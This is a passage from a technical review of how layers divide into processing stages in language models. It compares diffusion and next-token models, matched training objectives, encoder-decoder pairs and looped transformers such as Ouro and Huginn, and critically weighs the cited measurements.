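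The results held across languages, amounts of data and random starting weights. Networks trained with different objectives differed much more than networks trained from different starting weights. However, six layers are too few to locate stages precisely, and the experiment did not measure intrinsic dimension or matrix entropy.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models allow a similar comparison at a much larger scale. The most common kind, masked diffusion, extends BERT's training. For each text x, the training procedure draws a fraction t between 0 and 1, masks about that share of the tokens, and asks the model to restore them. The loss is

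L = −E[ (1/t) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x_t) ],

where x_t is the partly masked text, the sum runs over the masked positions, and E is the average over texts, fractions and choices of masked tokens. A text with few masked tokens contributes few terms, and the factor 1/t makes up for this. BERT uses a fixed 15 per cent instead, so it never learns to write from an almost empty page.

A diffusion model generates text by starting with a row of masks and running the whole network repeatedly, filling in some positions each time. It has two-way attention and can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning. It has the usual size and design of a generative language model but does not predict tokens from left to right.

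### LLaDA against Llama

LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model trained from scratch, with nearly the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B. Conzelmann and colleagues compared pairs of layers within each model by computing the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at the two layers, then averaging over tokens. In Llama, the early layers were distinct and the later ones more alike. In LLaDA, the early layers were by far the most alike, with almost identical vectors even 15 layers apart.

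Much of this similarity comes from a single coordinate of LLaDA's vectors, which Conzelmann and colleagues call a super-outlier. It stays large at every position through roughly the first half of the network, whereas an ordinary massive activation appears at only one or a few tokens. Removing it cut LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83 per cent to zero and left the model repeating one word. Removing Llama's largest coordinate lowered its accuracy by 4 points.

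One large coordinate shared by two layers can make them look redundant when they are not. Suppose a token's vector has the value 5 in one coordinate at both layers, and the rest of the vector has length 1 at each layer but points in perpendicular directions. The cosine similarity is 25/26, or about 0.96, although everything except that coordinate has changed. When Conzelmann and colleagues excluded the super-outlier, the measured similarity between LLaDA's layers fell but remained higher than that between Llama's.

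Probes also suggest that LLaDA's early layers do useful processing. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a linear probe for sentiment was 86.4 per cent accurate at layer 0 of LLaDA, 91.4 per cent at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 14. Most of the improvement therefore occurs in layers where the vectors barely seem to change. Accuracy rises similarly in Dream-7B, a diffusion model with a different training history, from 88.5 per cent at layer 0 to 97.6 per cent at layer 13.

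Compression experiments measure redundancy more directly. Conzelmann and colleagues set half of each model's weights to zero, taking more from either the early layers (58 per cent in the first, falling to 42 per cent in the last) or the late ones (the reverse). LLaDA did 8.4 per cent better when the early layers lost more, and Llama did 8.4 per cent worse. But with 70 per cent of its weights removed, LLaDA answered general questions better when the late layers lost more.

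These two models come from different groups and learned from different data, so the contrast between them is not yet evidence about the objective.

### A matched pair at 160 million parameters

To isolate the effect of the objective, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two models with the 12-layer architecture of Pythia-160M on the same 100 billion tokens, in the same order. One learned by next-token prediction and the other by masked diffusion. The table gives the average cosine similarity among the first four layers and among the last four.

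| Model | First four layers | Last four layers | First four, corrected | Last four, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 | 0.836 | 0.716 |
| Next-token | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.772 |

The published averages cover all 16 entries in each four-by-four block, including four that compare a layer with itself and always equal 1. The corrected columns exclude these four, which makes the gaps between the models a third larger. With or without the correction, the diffusion model's early layers are more alike than its late ones, while the next-token model's late layers are slightly more alike than its early ones.

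As in the large models, which layers were better to prune heavily depended on the training objective. The diffusion model did best when its early layers lost more weights. The next-token model did better when its late layers lost more, although the choice made little difference below about 40 per cent sparsity.

The small diffusion model has no super-outlier, so early layers can become more alike without one. The super-outlier may explain why the effect is much stronger in LLaDA. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute its absence in the small model to size, because earlier work found that outlying coordinates emerge in models above about 6.7 billion parameters.

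They also interpret the early layers of diffusion models as overtrained. Their evidence is the Hill exponent, computed from the k largest eigenvalues λ of WᵀW for each weight matrix W:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_{k+1}).

A low exponent means a few directions in the matrix are far stronger than the rest, which one theory of deep learning associates with heavy training. The exponent was unusually low in the early layers of LLaDA and of the small diffusion model. This is evidence of a difference in how the early layers learn, but calling them "overtrained" is an interpretation of the weights, and the matched experiment did not vary training length to test it.

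Conzelmann and colleagues describe the two small models as differing only in their objective, but their appendix shows that the diffusion model also has two-way attention, corrupted input and a loss at masked positions only. The experiment rules out data, size, depth and the placement of normalisation as explanations, but not the attention mask. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to know how much of a 0.06 gap might be due to chance, although the matching pruning result makes chance less likely.

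### Dream-7B and the influence of earlier training

Dream-7B started as Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary decoder, and was then trained with a diffusion objective. Conzelmann and colleagues found that its pattern of layer similarities is still almost the same as Qwen's, and so did *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026). If the current objective determined this pattern, Dream's should resemble LLaDA's instead.

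Goel and colleagues compared each layer only with the next. In LLaDA, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 in layers 1 to 13 and then declined, reaching its lowest values in layers 24 to 31. Qwen and Dream had no such plateau, and their similarity dipped at layers 2 to 6.

A step with a similarity of 0.95 can still move a vector by 32 per cent of its length, if that length stays the same, and many steps in new directions would add up to a larger change. Conzelmann and colleagues' comparison of distant layers is therefore the stronger evidence that LLaDA's early vectors stay close together.

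Goel and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens have similar vectors in LLaDA's early layers, and concluded that diffusion training produces representations of the whole text. However, they did not remove coordinates that have nearly the same large value at every position. Such a coordinate would also make neighbouring vectors similar, so the similarity may not come from information about the text.

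Dream's inherited profile does not mean that it uses its layers as Qwen does. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, estimated how much each connection inside the two models contributed to a correct answer. They kept the 1,000 strongest connections and calculated the average layer, weighted by contribution:

centre = Σ ℓ·A_ℓ / Σ A_ℓ,

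where A_ℓ is the total contribution at layer ℓ.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B | Llama 2 7B | DiffuLLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a short story | 17.5 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Naming a year later than a given one | 18.7 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 13.7 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 16.5 | 4.8 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

DiffuLLaMA is a diffusion model made from Llama 2. In both pairs, the centre moved about ten layers earlier on the tasks that depend on later text or on a final target. It moved less on the two tasks whose answers the preceding words determine, shifting two to three layers later for choosing a name and four to six layers earlier for naming a year. Removing the early components identified in this way reduced performance on the number task much more than removing random or late ones.

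So a model can keep its similarity profile while the layers that matter for a task change. Cosine similarity measures how much each layer turns a vector, and even a small turn may be decisive. Kong and colleagues note that diffusion training also changed the data and the way the model produces answers, so the objective alone does not explain the shift. They also analysed only problems that both models in a pair had solved.

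### Why Qwen fails after a few skipped layers

Goel and colleagues tested whether similar layers are dispensable by skipping the layers that changed their input least, never two in a row. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests. LLaDA has 32 layers and the others have 28.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base |
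|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

(The paper's introduction gives Qwen's average after two skips as about 63 per cent, which conflicts with its own detailed results.)

Qwen's collapse is compatible with the studies in which decoders still work well without a middle layer, because those studies mostly removed one layer at a time, and Qwen also loses little after one skip. If each further skip lowered its score by the same 4 per cent, Qwen would keep about 80 per cent of its score after six. The score falls much faster than that, partly because each skip moves the inputs of later layers further from those they received in training, and partly because the procedure skips the most dispensable layers first.

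The results also depend on the test. Lad and colleagues compared single next-token predictions, whereas a mathematics solution or a program contains many tokens, and one wrong token can spoil it. If a damaged model makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of tokens, only about 13 per cent of its 200-token solutions will contain no such mistake. Multiple-choice tests are less sensitive to these errors, which may be why Llama 2 7B kept more of its performance on HellaSwag after losing a similar share of its layers.

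Diffusion models can fill in the easiest tokens first, but this cannot fully explain why LLaDA survives, since Dream also generates by diffusion and fails about as quickly as Qwen.

Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skips than Qwen, but this conclusion depends on comparing Dream's base version with Qwen's Instruct version. When both are Instruct models, Dream does slightly worse than Qwen after four skips.

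LLaDA's tolerance for skipped layers is also limited. Skipping six random layers left it with 77 per cent of its score on school mathematics and 36 per cent on one programming test, compared with 94 and 83 per cent when the selected layers were skipped. Skipping eight layers, without the rule against skipping neighbouring ones, left it with 40 and 8 per cent. Even in LLaDA, a run of similar layers does necessary work.

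### Changing the objective partway through

The results from Dream suggest that a model's first training objective has a lasting effect. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) supports this with a more controlled experiment and shows where in the network the effect lies. Touchent and de la Clergerie started from a French version of the encoder ModernBERT, with 22 layers and about 150 million parameters. They trained one copy on 10 billion tokens of medical text by next-token prediction with a causal mask, and another by masked prediction. They then trained both copies on a billion tokens by masked prediction with two-way attention.

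To compare the results layer by layer, they divided the difference between the two copies by the difference between two masked runs with different random seeds:

r_ℓ = [1 − CKA(next-token, masked)] / [1 − CKA(masked, masked′)].

A ratio of 1 means that changing the objective made no more difference than chance. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in later layers. Further masked training did not erase the difference, even when it lasted as long as the next-token phase.

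The later layers are less informative than the ratio suggests. They differ greatly even between two masked runs, which can hide an effect of the objective. Both copies had also just finished training on the same output task, so we would expect their late layers to be similar. The experiment cannot show that next-token and masked models have similar late layers while still training on different tasks.

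The early changes appear to matter for performance. The copy with the next-token phase scored 61.6 on eight medical tasks, and the fully masked copy scored 58.9. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during the next-token phase, the score fell to 59.3, but when they froze layers 8 to 14, it was 61.2. They did not test whether freezing the early layers also lowers the score of a fully masked run, so part of the drop could come from early layers that never adapted to medical French.

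Copying the fully trained early layers into the masked model did not transfer the benefit either and slightly lowered the model's score on one task. The later layers had evidently adapted to the early layers they were trained with.

The reverse detour, from next-token to masked training and back, had a much smaller lasting effect on the 270-million-parameter decoder Gemma-3. The overall difference was 26 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in a larger version of the encoder. One possible reason is that next-token training overwrites more because it gives feedback at every position. But the two models also differ in design and language.

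In both this experiment and the 160-million-parameter pair, the early layers differed markedly, as well as the late ones. If the objective acted mainly through the required output, it should change the late layers most, as it does in speech models. Two-way attention is a plausible reason for the early differences, because it lets even the first layer use later words, which a causal mask hides.

### Paired encoders and decoders

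The Ettin suite, released with *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), contains the best models for the next measurements. It pairs encoders with decoders at six sizes, from 17 million to one billion parameters and from 7 to 28 layers. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and training data, up to two trillion tokens, but differ in objective and attention mask. Comparing them avoids the differences in size, data, tokenizer and normalisation between BERT and Pythia.

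The published comparison so far covers the models' final performance, not their layers. Encoders did better at classification and search, and decoders at generating text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2, while a 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2.

Weller and colleagues also continued training finished decoders on masked prediction, and finished encoders on next-token prediction, for 50 billion more tokens. The converted models generally still performed worse than models trained on the better-suited objective from the start. However, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), another controlled comparison, found that further masked training helps a next-token model more than it helps a masked one. Weller and colleagues suspect this advantage exists only in shorter training, since the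 models in that study saw 100 billion tokens. Examining the layers of the converted Ettin models could show whether they perform worse because, like Dream, they keep their old profile.

Without such pairs, even a large difference between encoders and decoders is hard to interpret. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed five encoders and five decoders for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them. With probe scores corrected for chance, the best layer fell in the last fifth of the network in 0.9 per cent of cases for decoders and 7.4 per cent for encoders. With uncorrected scores, the figures were 0.5 and 29.7 per cent. The encoders had at most 570 million parameters and the decoders at least 14 billion, so the gap could be due to size as easily as objective. Both groups shared a rough order, in which word frequency became most readable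 at earlier layers than emotional and sensory meaning.

### Measurements still missing

The matched runs show that changing the objective, along with its mask and input, can change a layer profile even when the architecture stays fixed. The evidence comes from six-layer models and models of about 150 million parameters. LLaDA, at eight billion parameters, is a less controlled example. This is evidence that neither architecture nor depth alone determines the whole profile.

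Published work does not yet test the claim that autoregression causes mid-depth compression. No one appears to have published intrinsic dimension, matrix entropy or layer-by-layer embedding scores for the Ettin pairs or the 160-million-parameter pair, or the entropy of their provisional predictions, which would test late sharpening. Image models lack even a published pair of layer profiles from networks that differ only in whether they predict patches in order or fill in hidden ones.

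Matrix entropy would be especially interesting to measure in LLaDA. In the earlier example, suppose all 100 tokens of a text have the value 5 in one coordinate, while the rest of each vector has length 1 and points in its own direction. The entropy is then 0.34, compared with a maximum of 4.61. If LLaDA's super-outlier dominates to that extent, LLaDA would show strong compression, probably in its first half, even though it never learned to predict the next token. Its intrinsic dimension might still be ordinary, since a component shared by every vector does not affect that measure.

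To separate the effect of the objective from that of the attention mask, researchers would need to train a third model alongside the usual causal next-token model and two-way masked-prediction model. The third model could use masked prediction with a causal mask, which works even if it makes the task harder, whereas next-token prediction does not work with ordinary two-way attention. Any difference between the two masked-prediction models would then come from the attention mask. A difference between the two causal models could come from the prediction target, the masking of input tokens or the number of tokens that count towards the training loss.

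## Looped, weight-shared and recurrent-depth transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of these models, write the basic design as

h₀ = P(x), h_{r+1} = F(h_r), ŷ = G(h_R),

where F is the repeated block and R is the number of loops. P and G can contain ordinary layers that run only once: prelude layers before the loops and coda layers after them. Many models also use input injection, which gives every loop a fresh copy of the prelude's output. The model joins that copy, e, to the current state h and multiplies the combined vector by a learned matrix W_I to bring it back to the usual width.

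Suppose a model has two prelude layers, a block of three layers (A, B and C) that runs four times, and two coda layers. It has seven distinct layers but performs 16 layer operations, which researchers call virtual layers. Layer A serves as virtual layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. If stages depend on total depth, A should act as an early layer the first time it runs (at 19 per cent of the depth) and as a fairly late one the last time (at 75 per cent). If stages depend on position within the block, A should act in much the same way every time, and the sequence of stages should occur four times. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities in an ordinary transformer, because each of its layers runs at only one depth.

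Sharing weights does not guarantee the second outcome, because A receives a different state in each loop. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped transformers to follow an eight-step path through a graph. In one model, the provisional answer moved about one step per loop on some inputs and about two on others. In another, they froze the layers and trained a linear map that changed only the state entering one extra loop. One version of the map made that loop advance one step in 99.6 per cent of cases, up from 48.2 per cent without the map. Another version made it advance two steps in 98.2 per cent of cases.

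### Mixing profiles that repeat in every loop

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for stages in four looped decoders.

| Model | Prelude, block and coda layers | Loops in training (fixed or average) | Input injection | What it normalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | sublayer inputs and outputs, and the stream after each loop |
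| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | sublayer inputs, and the stream after every sublayer |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | sublayer inputs |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | sublayer inputs |

The retrofitted model started as Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary decoder, and was then trained further with some of its middle layers looped. The other three had loops from the start of training. All four predict the next token.

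The main measurement is the Mixing Score, which describes how widely a layer's attention spreads:

Mixing Score = (1/(T−1)) Σ H(αᵢ) / ln i,

where αᵢ is the set of weights that token i gives to the i tokens it can see, H is their entropy, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. The score is 1 if every token attends evenly to everything before it and 0 if each puts all its weight on one token. If the eighth token splits its attention equally between two tokens, it contributes ln 2 / ln 8, or one-third. The score cannot tell an attention sink from a head that looks at the previous token, because both concentrate the weight in one place.

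Blayney and colleagues averaged the score over all heads and 256 school mathematics problems. The profile repeated in every loop rather than stretching over the whole run of virtual layers, and each layer's score soon became nearly constant. Results were very similar on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning.

To test whether each repetition's profile resembles an ordinary model's, they correlated it with the profile of a control model without loops. The control was Llama 3.2 1B for three of the models and, for Parcae, a model of the same size trained with a single pass through its layers. The average correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn.

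The two highest figures, for retrofitted Llama and Parcae, overstate the resemblance of the looped layers. Their profiles also include the prelude and coda, which run only once and so add the same values to every loop's profile. These layers account for eight of the 14 points for retrofitted Llama and 12 of the 18 for Parcae. Ouro has no prelude or coda, so its lower figure is a cleaner test. Its first loop scored 0.64, which implies an average of about 0.41 for the other three loops. That is a moderate match, although Llama was also trained on different data.

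Parcae was trained with a random number of loops, occasionally just one, which might have taught it an ordinary model's stages. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small models that always ran four loops and had a loss only after the last one. With blocks of 4, 8 or 12 layers, the models still developed a repeating sequence of broad and narrow attention. Models with a prelude and coda but no input injection matched an ordinary 12-layer model most closely. The result is only suggestive because these models were trained on just 3.7 billion tokens, but the training setup removed the most obvious reason for intermediate loops to resemble complete networks.

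Ouro's developers built the larger 2.6B model by training a 24-layer block, duplicating it to make 48 layers, and continuing training. Each half of the resulting block resembles Llama's full profile, so the stages occur twice per loop. If relative position within the block alone determined the stages, they should have spread out over all 48 layers. The layers evidently kept the roles they had learned before the duplication.

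### Embeddings and predictions within a loop

Blayney and colleagues also trained linear probes on the average of all token vectors at every virtual layer to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. Probe accuracy was generally highest in the middle of the block. Logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end of the block, as it does towards the end of an ordinary decoder.

The entropy of the provisional predictions measures late sharpening more directly. It followed the ordinary profile within each loop and did not fall meaningfully from one loop to the next. If sharpening depended on total depth, the distribution should have narrowed mainly in the last loop. In models with a coda, though, much of the narrowing may happen in layers that run only once. In those models, the neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens are mostly in the coda, whereas in Ouro they are in the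 looped block.

This leaves Ouro with an unusual problem. Every loop ends with a prediction, but the next loop has to begin with the same early layers as the first. Training encourages readable predictions at these points, because the loss covers all the loops. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* gives it as

L = Σ p(t|x) L⁽ᵗ⁾ − β H(p),

where L⁽ᵗ⁾ is the next-token loss after loop t, p(t|x) is the learned probability of stopping there, and the last term discourages the model from always choosing the same stopping point. (*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) tests Ouro on requests that require several software tools.)

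In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy starts high, falls and then rises again. The early layers move the vectors out of the format that the output matrix reads, and the late layers move them back. Blayney and colleagues call this "repeated detokenization", though it differs from joining word pieces. It is closer to what happens at the start of any decoder, where a vector that stands for a particular token becomes a representation of its context.

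*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured the same return in Ouro 2.6B. The logit lens's top token matched the token the model went on to produce at 1 to 7 per cent of positions in mid-loop and at 64 to 71 per cent at the ends of loops. Much of this change comes right at the end. One layer before the final output, the logit-lens distribution still had a KL divergence of 0.8 nats from the final one, more than the 0.5 nats at the end of the second loop.

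They also tested how information crosses from one loop to the next. For a state at virtual layer v and a later one at layer t, they estimated

J_v = E[∂h_t / ∂h_v],

the average effect of a small change at v on the state at t. Multiplying a state by this matrix gives a linear estimate of what it contributes later, which the unembedding can turn into tokens. They gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The middle layers of the first loop yielded words such as "boots" and "footwear", and those of the second yielded "Italy". The linear map carried "Italy" to the end of the second loop but not into the middle of the third, even though that part of the network also represented it.

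Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its result into a prediction-like state, from which the next loop rebuilds the concept. The concept may still be present at the loop boundary despite the failure of an average linear map, since later layers may recover it through a non-linear route that varies between texts. That failure does fit the U-shaped logit-lens curve, which comes from a separate method and a smaller Ouro model.

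### Why Huginn departs from the pattern

Huginn's mixing profile also repeats, but it does not resemble an ordinary decoder's. Blayney and colleagues think its normalisation is the reason. Huginn rescales the residual stream after every sublayer, so no token's vector can grow far longer than the others, and massive activations cannot form. Without them, the attention sinks that narrow mixing in the middle of other decoders may not form either.

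To test this, they removed the output of the MLP that creates the massive activations in retrofitted Llama, and the model's profile no longer resembled Llama's. This result offers limited support because the trained model may have come to rely on these outliers, and most of the decoders that Sun and colleagues trained with smaller outliers kept their attention sinks. A short block does not sufficiently explain Huginn's behavior either, because Blayney and colleagues saw stages in their own small models with four looped layers.

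Huginn's four looped layers still have distinct roles. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the model for 16 loops on 100 arithmetic questions. They decoded the hidden state after every layer in every loop, using both the logit lens and a "coda lens" that first passes the state through the two coda layers. After each of the first three layers in the block, the logit lens mostly produced numbers. After the fourth, it produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", but the coda lens decoded the same vectors almost entirely as numbers. This pattern recurred in every loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to serve both the next loop and the coda.

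Wang and Reid report nearly the opposite for the logit lens. In their data, the probability it assigns to the correct next token peaks after the last layer of each loop, though this probability never exceeds about 0.045 before the coda. The results could differ because Wang and Reid used answers to chat questions instead of arithmetic, or because the two studies number their states one layer apart.

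Lu and colleagues found little sign that Huginn works through a calculation one loop at a time. On 67 questions that it answered correctly, the intermediate and final results became readable together during the first few loops. If it were calculating step by step, then for a question such as 2 × 3 + 1, the 6 should have appeared clearly before the 7. When the model answered school mathematics questions without writing out its steps, more loops also helped little. Accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with four loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and then stopped improving. With written steps, it was 24.9 per cent.

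The benefit of extra loops depends heavily on the task. According to Le and colleagues, Huginn's HellaSwag score rises from 58.5 per cent with eight loops to 64.7 with 16 and 65.2 with 32. Blayney and colleagues found that probe accuracy improved greatly over roughly the first ten loops, then levelled off. The quality of Huginn's representations thus depends partly on total depth, even while its layers repeat the same pattern of attention.

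Input injection helps explain why the later loops do not turn into late stages. Wang and Reid set the injected input to zero from the eighth loop on and tracked the answer's rank among all tokens. The median rank was 11 just before the cut, 2,749 one loop later, and about 40,000 after that, which is no better than chance. When they instead switched to a different question's input, the model gave the new question's answer in all 30 tests, including when the switch came at loop 12 of 16. The state therefore retains information for only about two loops, and Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the input.

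### Fixed points

If a loop returns exactly the state it received, all further loops do the same thing. To study when this happens, Blayney and colleagues write one loop as

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + N(x_t, e),

where A carries the old state forward, B brings in the input e, and N contains the non-linear work of the layers. Without N, the state has a fixed point x* = (I − A)⁻¹ B e, and the distance to it obeys

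x_t − x* = Aᵗ (x₀ − x*).

The distance shrinks to zero from every starting state only if the spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value among A's eigenvalues, is below 1. If A multiplies every vector by 0.5, ten loops reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value. In a pre-normalised model without input injection, the residual connection carries the old state forward unchanged, so A is the identity matrix, ρ(A) is 1, and the linear part does not shrink the distance.

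The measured values for the retrofitted models were 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. Huginn's value was 0.24, but this is hard to interpret because Huginn normalises its stream, which breaks the equation's separation into linear and non-linear parts. The same problem rules out the analysis for Ouro. Even where the equation holds, a value below 1 does not guarantee a fixed point, because the non-linear part, N, can still push the state away.

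Input injection favours stability even before training. If the entries of a D × D matrix are random with standard deviation σ, its spectral radius is close to σ√D for large D. With standard Xavier initialisation, this is about 0.82 for W_I. In tests on untrained 12-layer networks, input injection led to fixed points with most normalisation arrangements, but not with Ouro's.

In the trained models, the states of Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae quickly approached their values at loop 128, while Ouro's kept drifting. Without a system prompt, the states of only about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens circled or slid instead of settling.

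When the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer's output reaches a fixed point of its own. Suppose A, B and C are now the three layers of the earlier example. If running A, B and C on the state X returns X, then running B, C and A on A(X) returns A(X). The model therefore repeats a closed cycle, with a different state after each layer. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention weights change between loops by at most a constant times the change in its input, so attention settles as the input does.

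Once the state has converged, the stages must repeat, because the same layer given the same input produces the same output. The late loops of Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae therefore add little evidence about whether stages follow position or total depth. The early loops, before convergence, are more informative. So is Ouro, which never converges but still repeats its stages over the four loops it was trained to run. The theorem also does not determine what the repeated profile looks like, so its resemblance to the profile of ordinary decoders remains a finding about training.

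### Running more loops than in training

Blayney and colleagues next varied stability directly by replacing A in the smallest Parcae design (140 million parameters) with a single number ρ that multiplies the whole state. They trained versions with ρ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and one that learned its own values. Training used eight loops on average and at most 16, and the tests used up to 128.

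With ρ at 1.0, the residual stream kept growing and perplexity rose once the model went beyond the trained range, and its mixing profile drifted far from the one at loop 16. With ρ at 0.25, the profile stayed close to its loop-16 shape through loop 128, and perplexity remained steady. The pretrained models at the two extremes fit this pattern, as retrofitted Llama kept its stages with extra loops and Ouro lost them. Earlier tests found that Ouro's performance declines beyond its four trained loops, while Huginn's holds steady or improves.

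The sweep is good evidence that instability makes stages drift, because the models otherwise have the same design. At 128 loops, the stable model repeats a short sequence of stages, and the unstable model's sequence breaks down. This also counts against a strict total-depth account, in which stages stretch over however many steps a network takes, so 128 loops should produce one long, slow sequence.

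### What still depends on total depth

Wang and Reid compared the effects of position within the loop and total depth, using the matrices J_v from Ouro. When they measured each layer's effect on the final output, two matrices became smoothly less similar as the number of virtual layers between them grew. Two uses of the same layer in different loops were no more alike (0.68) than an average pair (0.71). When they measured each layer's effect at the end of its own loop, matrices from the same position in different loops had a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for random pairs. In Huginn, the similarity was 0.999 for two loops at the same distance from their targets.

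Both descriptions are correct, for different questions. A layer has much the same effect within each loop, but its effect on the final answer depends on how many steps remain. Intermediate results can also progress from one loop to the next, even though the procedure repeats. Ouro had the answer to an easy question about Paris by the end of its first loop and found "Italy" in the second, but its middle layers settled on the answer to 47 + 38 only in the fourth.

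The Mixing Score would miss such differences, because two loops can spread their attention equally widely while attending to different tokens. Wu and colleagues showed that the choice of tokens affects Ouro's answers. They lightly fine-tuned the model on a task that requires tracking a letter as it passes from person to person, and trained a linear map that steers the state entering loops 2 to 4. The model answered 251 of 256 long questions correctly with the map and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers.

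*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison because its models differ only in how they use their layers. All are decoders with the width of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a depth of 24 layers, counting a layer each time it runs. One model ran a four-layer block six times. Another ran four unshared layers, then a four-layer block four times, then four more unshared layers. In both, the relative size of attention's contribution to the residual stream rose and fell in a four-layer cycle.

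The same cycle appeared in a model without shared weights. Kapl and colleagues grew this model during training by repeatedly duplicating middle layers and letting the copies diverge. Together with the doubled stages of Ouro 2.6B, this suggests that a repeating profile can arise when layers begin as copies of one another, as well as when they share weights.

Total depth also affected these models. The looped and grown models changed their provisional predictions more in the last virtual layers than an ordinary 24-layer decoder did, and their accuracy on a variable-tracking task kept improving after the ordinary model's had levelled off. The late steps were therefore still useful, even where the weights had already run several times.

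The fully looped model lost much more accuracy than the ordinary one after a single layer swap in the middle. The version with its own first and last layers and the grown model were both about as tolerant as the ordinary model. The fully looped model has residual connections, so those connections do not guarantee tolerance to reordering. Kapl and colleagues hypothesise that growing lets a model learn distinct first and last layers around a middle that works like a loosely tied loop.

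*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) reports smoother behaviour than Lu and colleagues did. Its GPT-2-sized model has three separate loops, made of layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps became small after five to ten repetitions, while the move from one loop to the next was much larger than an average step. The paper calls successive steps "increasingly orthogonal", but their cosine of 0.5 to 0.65 is an angle of 49 to 60 degrees, well short of a right angle. Part of the large move between loops may come from random noise the model adds when it starts a new loop.

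Pappone and colleagues compared states after complete passes through a block of one or two layers, whereas the jumps in Huginn occur between the layers inside a block. Both results are consistent with changes being large when the model switches to different weights and small when it reuses the same ones.

Repeated layers do not fully replace distinct ones. Le and colleagues describe a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues of models trained on 250 billion tokens, each performing 24 layer operations. A 12-layer block run twice had a higher perplexity than 24 distinct layers (7.90 against 7.40) but scored five points higher on mathematics. A four-layer block run six times scored 4.5 points lower on mathematics than the model with 24 distinct layers.

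### What looping can say about the causes

These results weaken the idea that total depth alone determines the order of the stages. The evidence is less clear on whether stages can exist without a compression valley. Blayney and colleagues say in their main text that looped models do not consistently compress the residual stream, but their appendix shows that matrix entropy in the retrofitted models and Parcae broadly follows that of their ordinary counterparts. Only Ouro combines recognisable stages with an unusual entropy profile, which changes from loop to loop, probably because the model normalises its residual stream after each loop. The case for stages without the usual valley therefore depends on Ouro alone, and its match is imperfect, with a moderate correlation of 0.47. The ablation in retrofitted Llama gives some support to the Mix-Compress-Refine account, which ties the stages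 to massive activations.

Looped models also don't test whether the stages depend on the training objective, because all four main models are trained to predict the next token. Ouro is trained to do so after every loop, which encourages each loop to act as a complete decoder. Retrofitted Llama provides the least independent evidence, because its layers had learned their roles before looping was added.

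The order of repetition may also matter. The four models run their layers in the order ABCABC, but a model can instead run them in the order AABBCC, as MobileLLM-LS does according to Le and colleagues. The reusable blocks that Jacobs and colleagues fitted to vision transformers use the AABBCC order, and their phases span the whole depth. In this order, layers that come later in the block always run at a greater total depth, so the two explanations again make similar predictions.

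Older encoders with shared weights could help separate the effects of looping from those of next-token prediction. ALBERT is trained by masked prediction and, as Le and colleagues explain, can share attention, MLPs or both across its layers. Its standard form applies a single layer 12 or more times, so any stages would have to develop over the repetitions rather than within a block. Its flat anisotropy profile doesn't settle whether they do, because BERT and RoBERTa also have flat profiles without sharing weights. Measuring ALBERT's intrinsic dimension, or the entropy of its predictions for masked words, after each repetition would be more informative.

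## Theories of why layers would divide into stages

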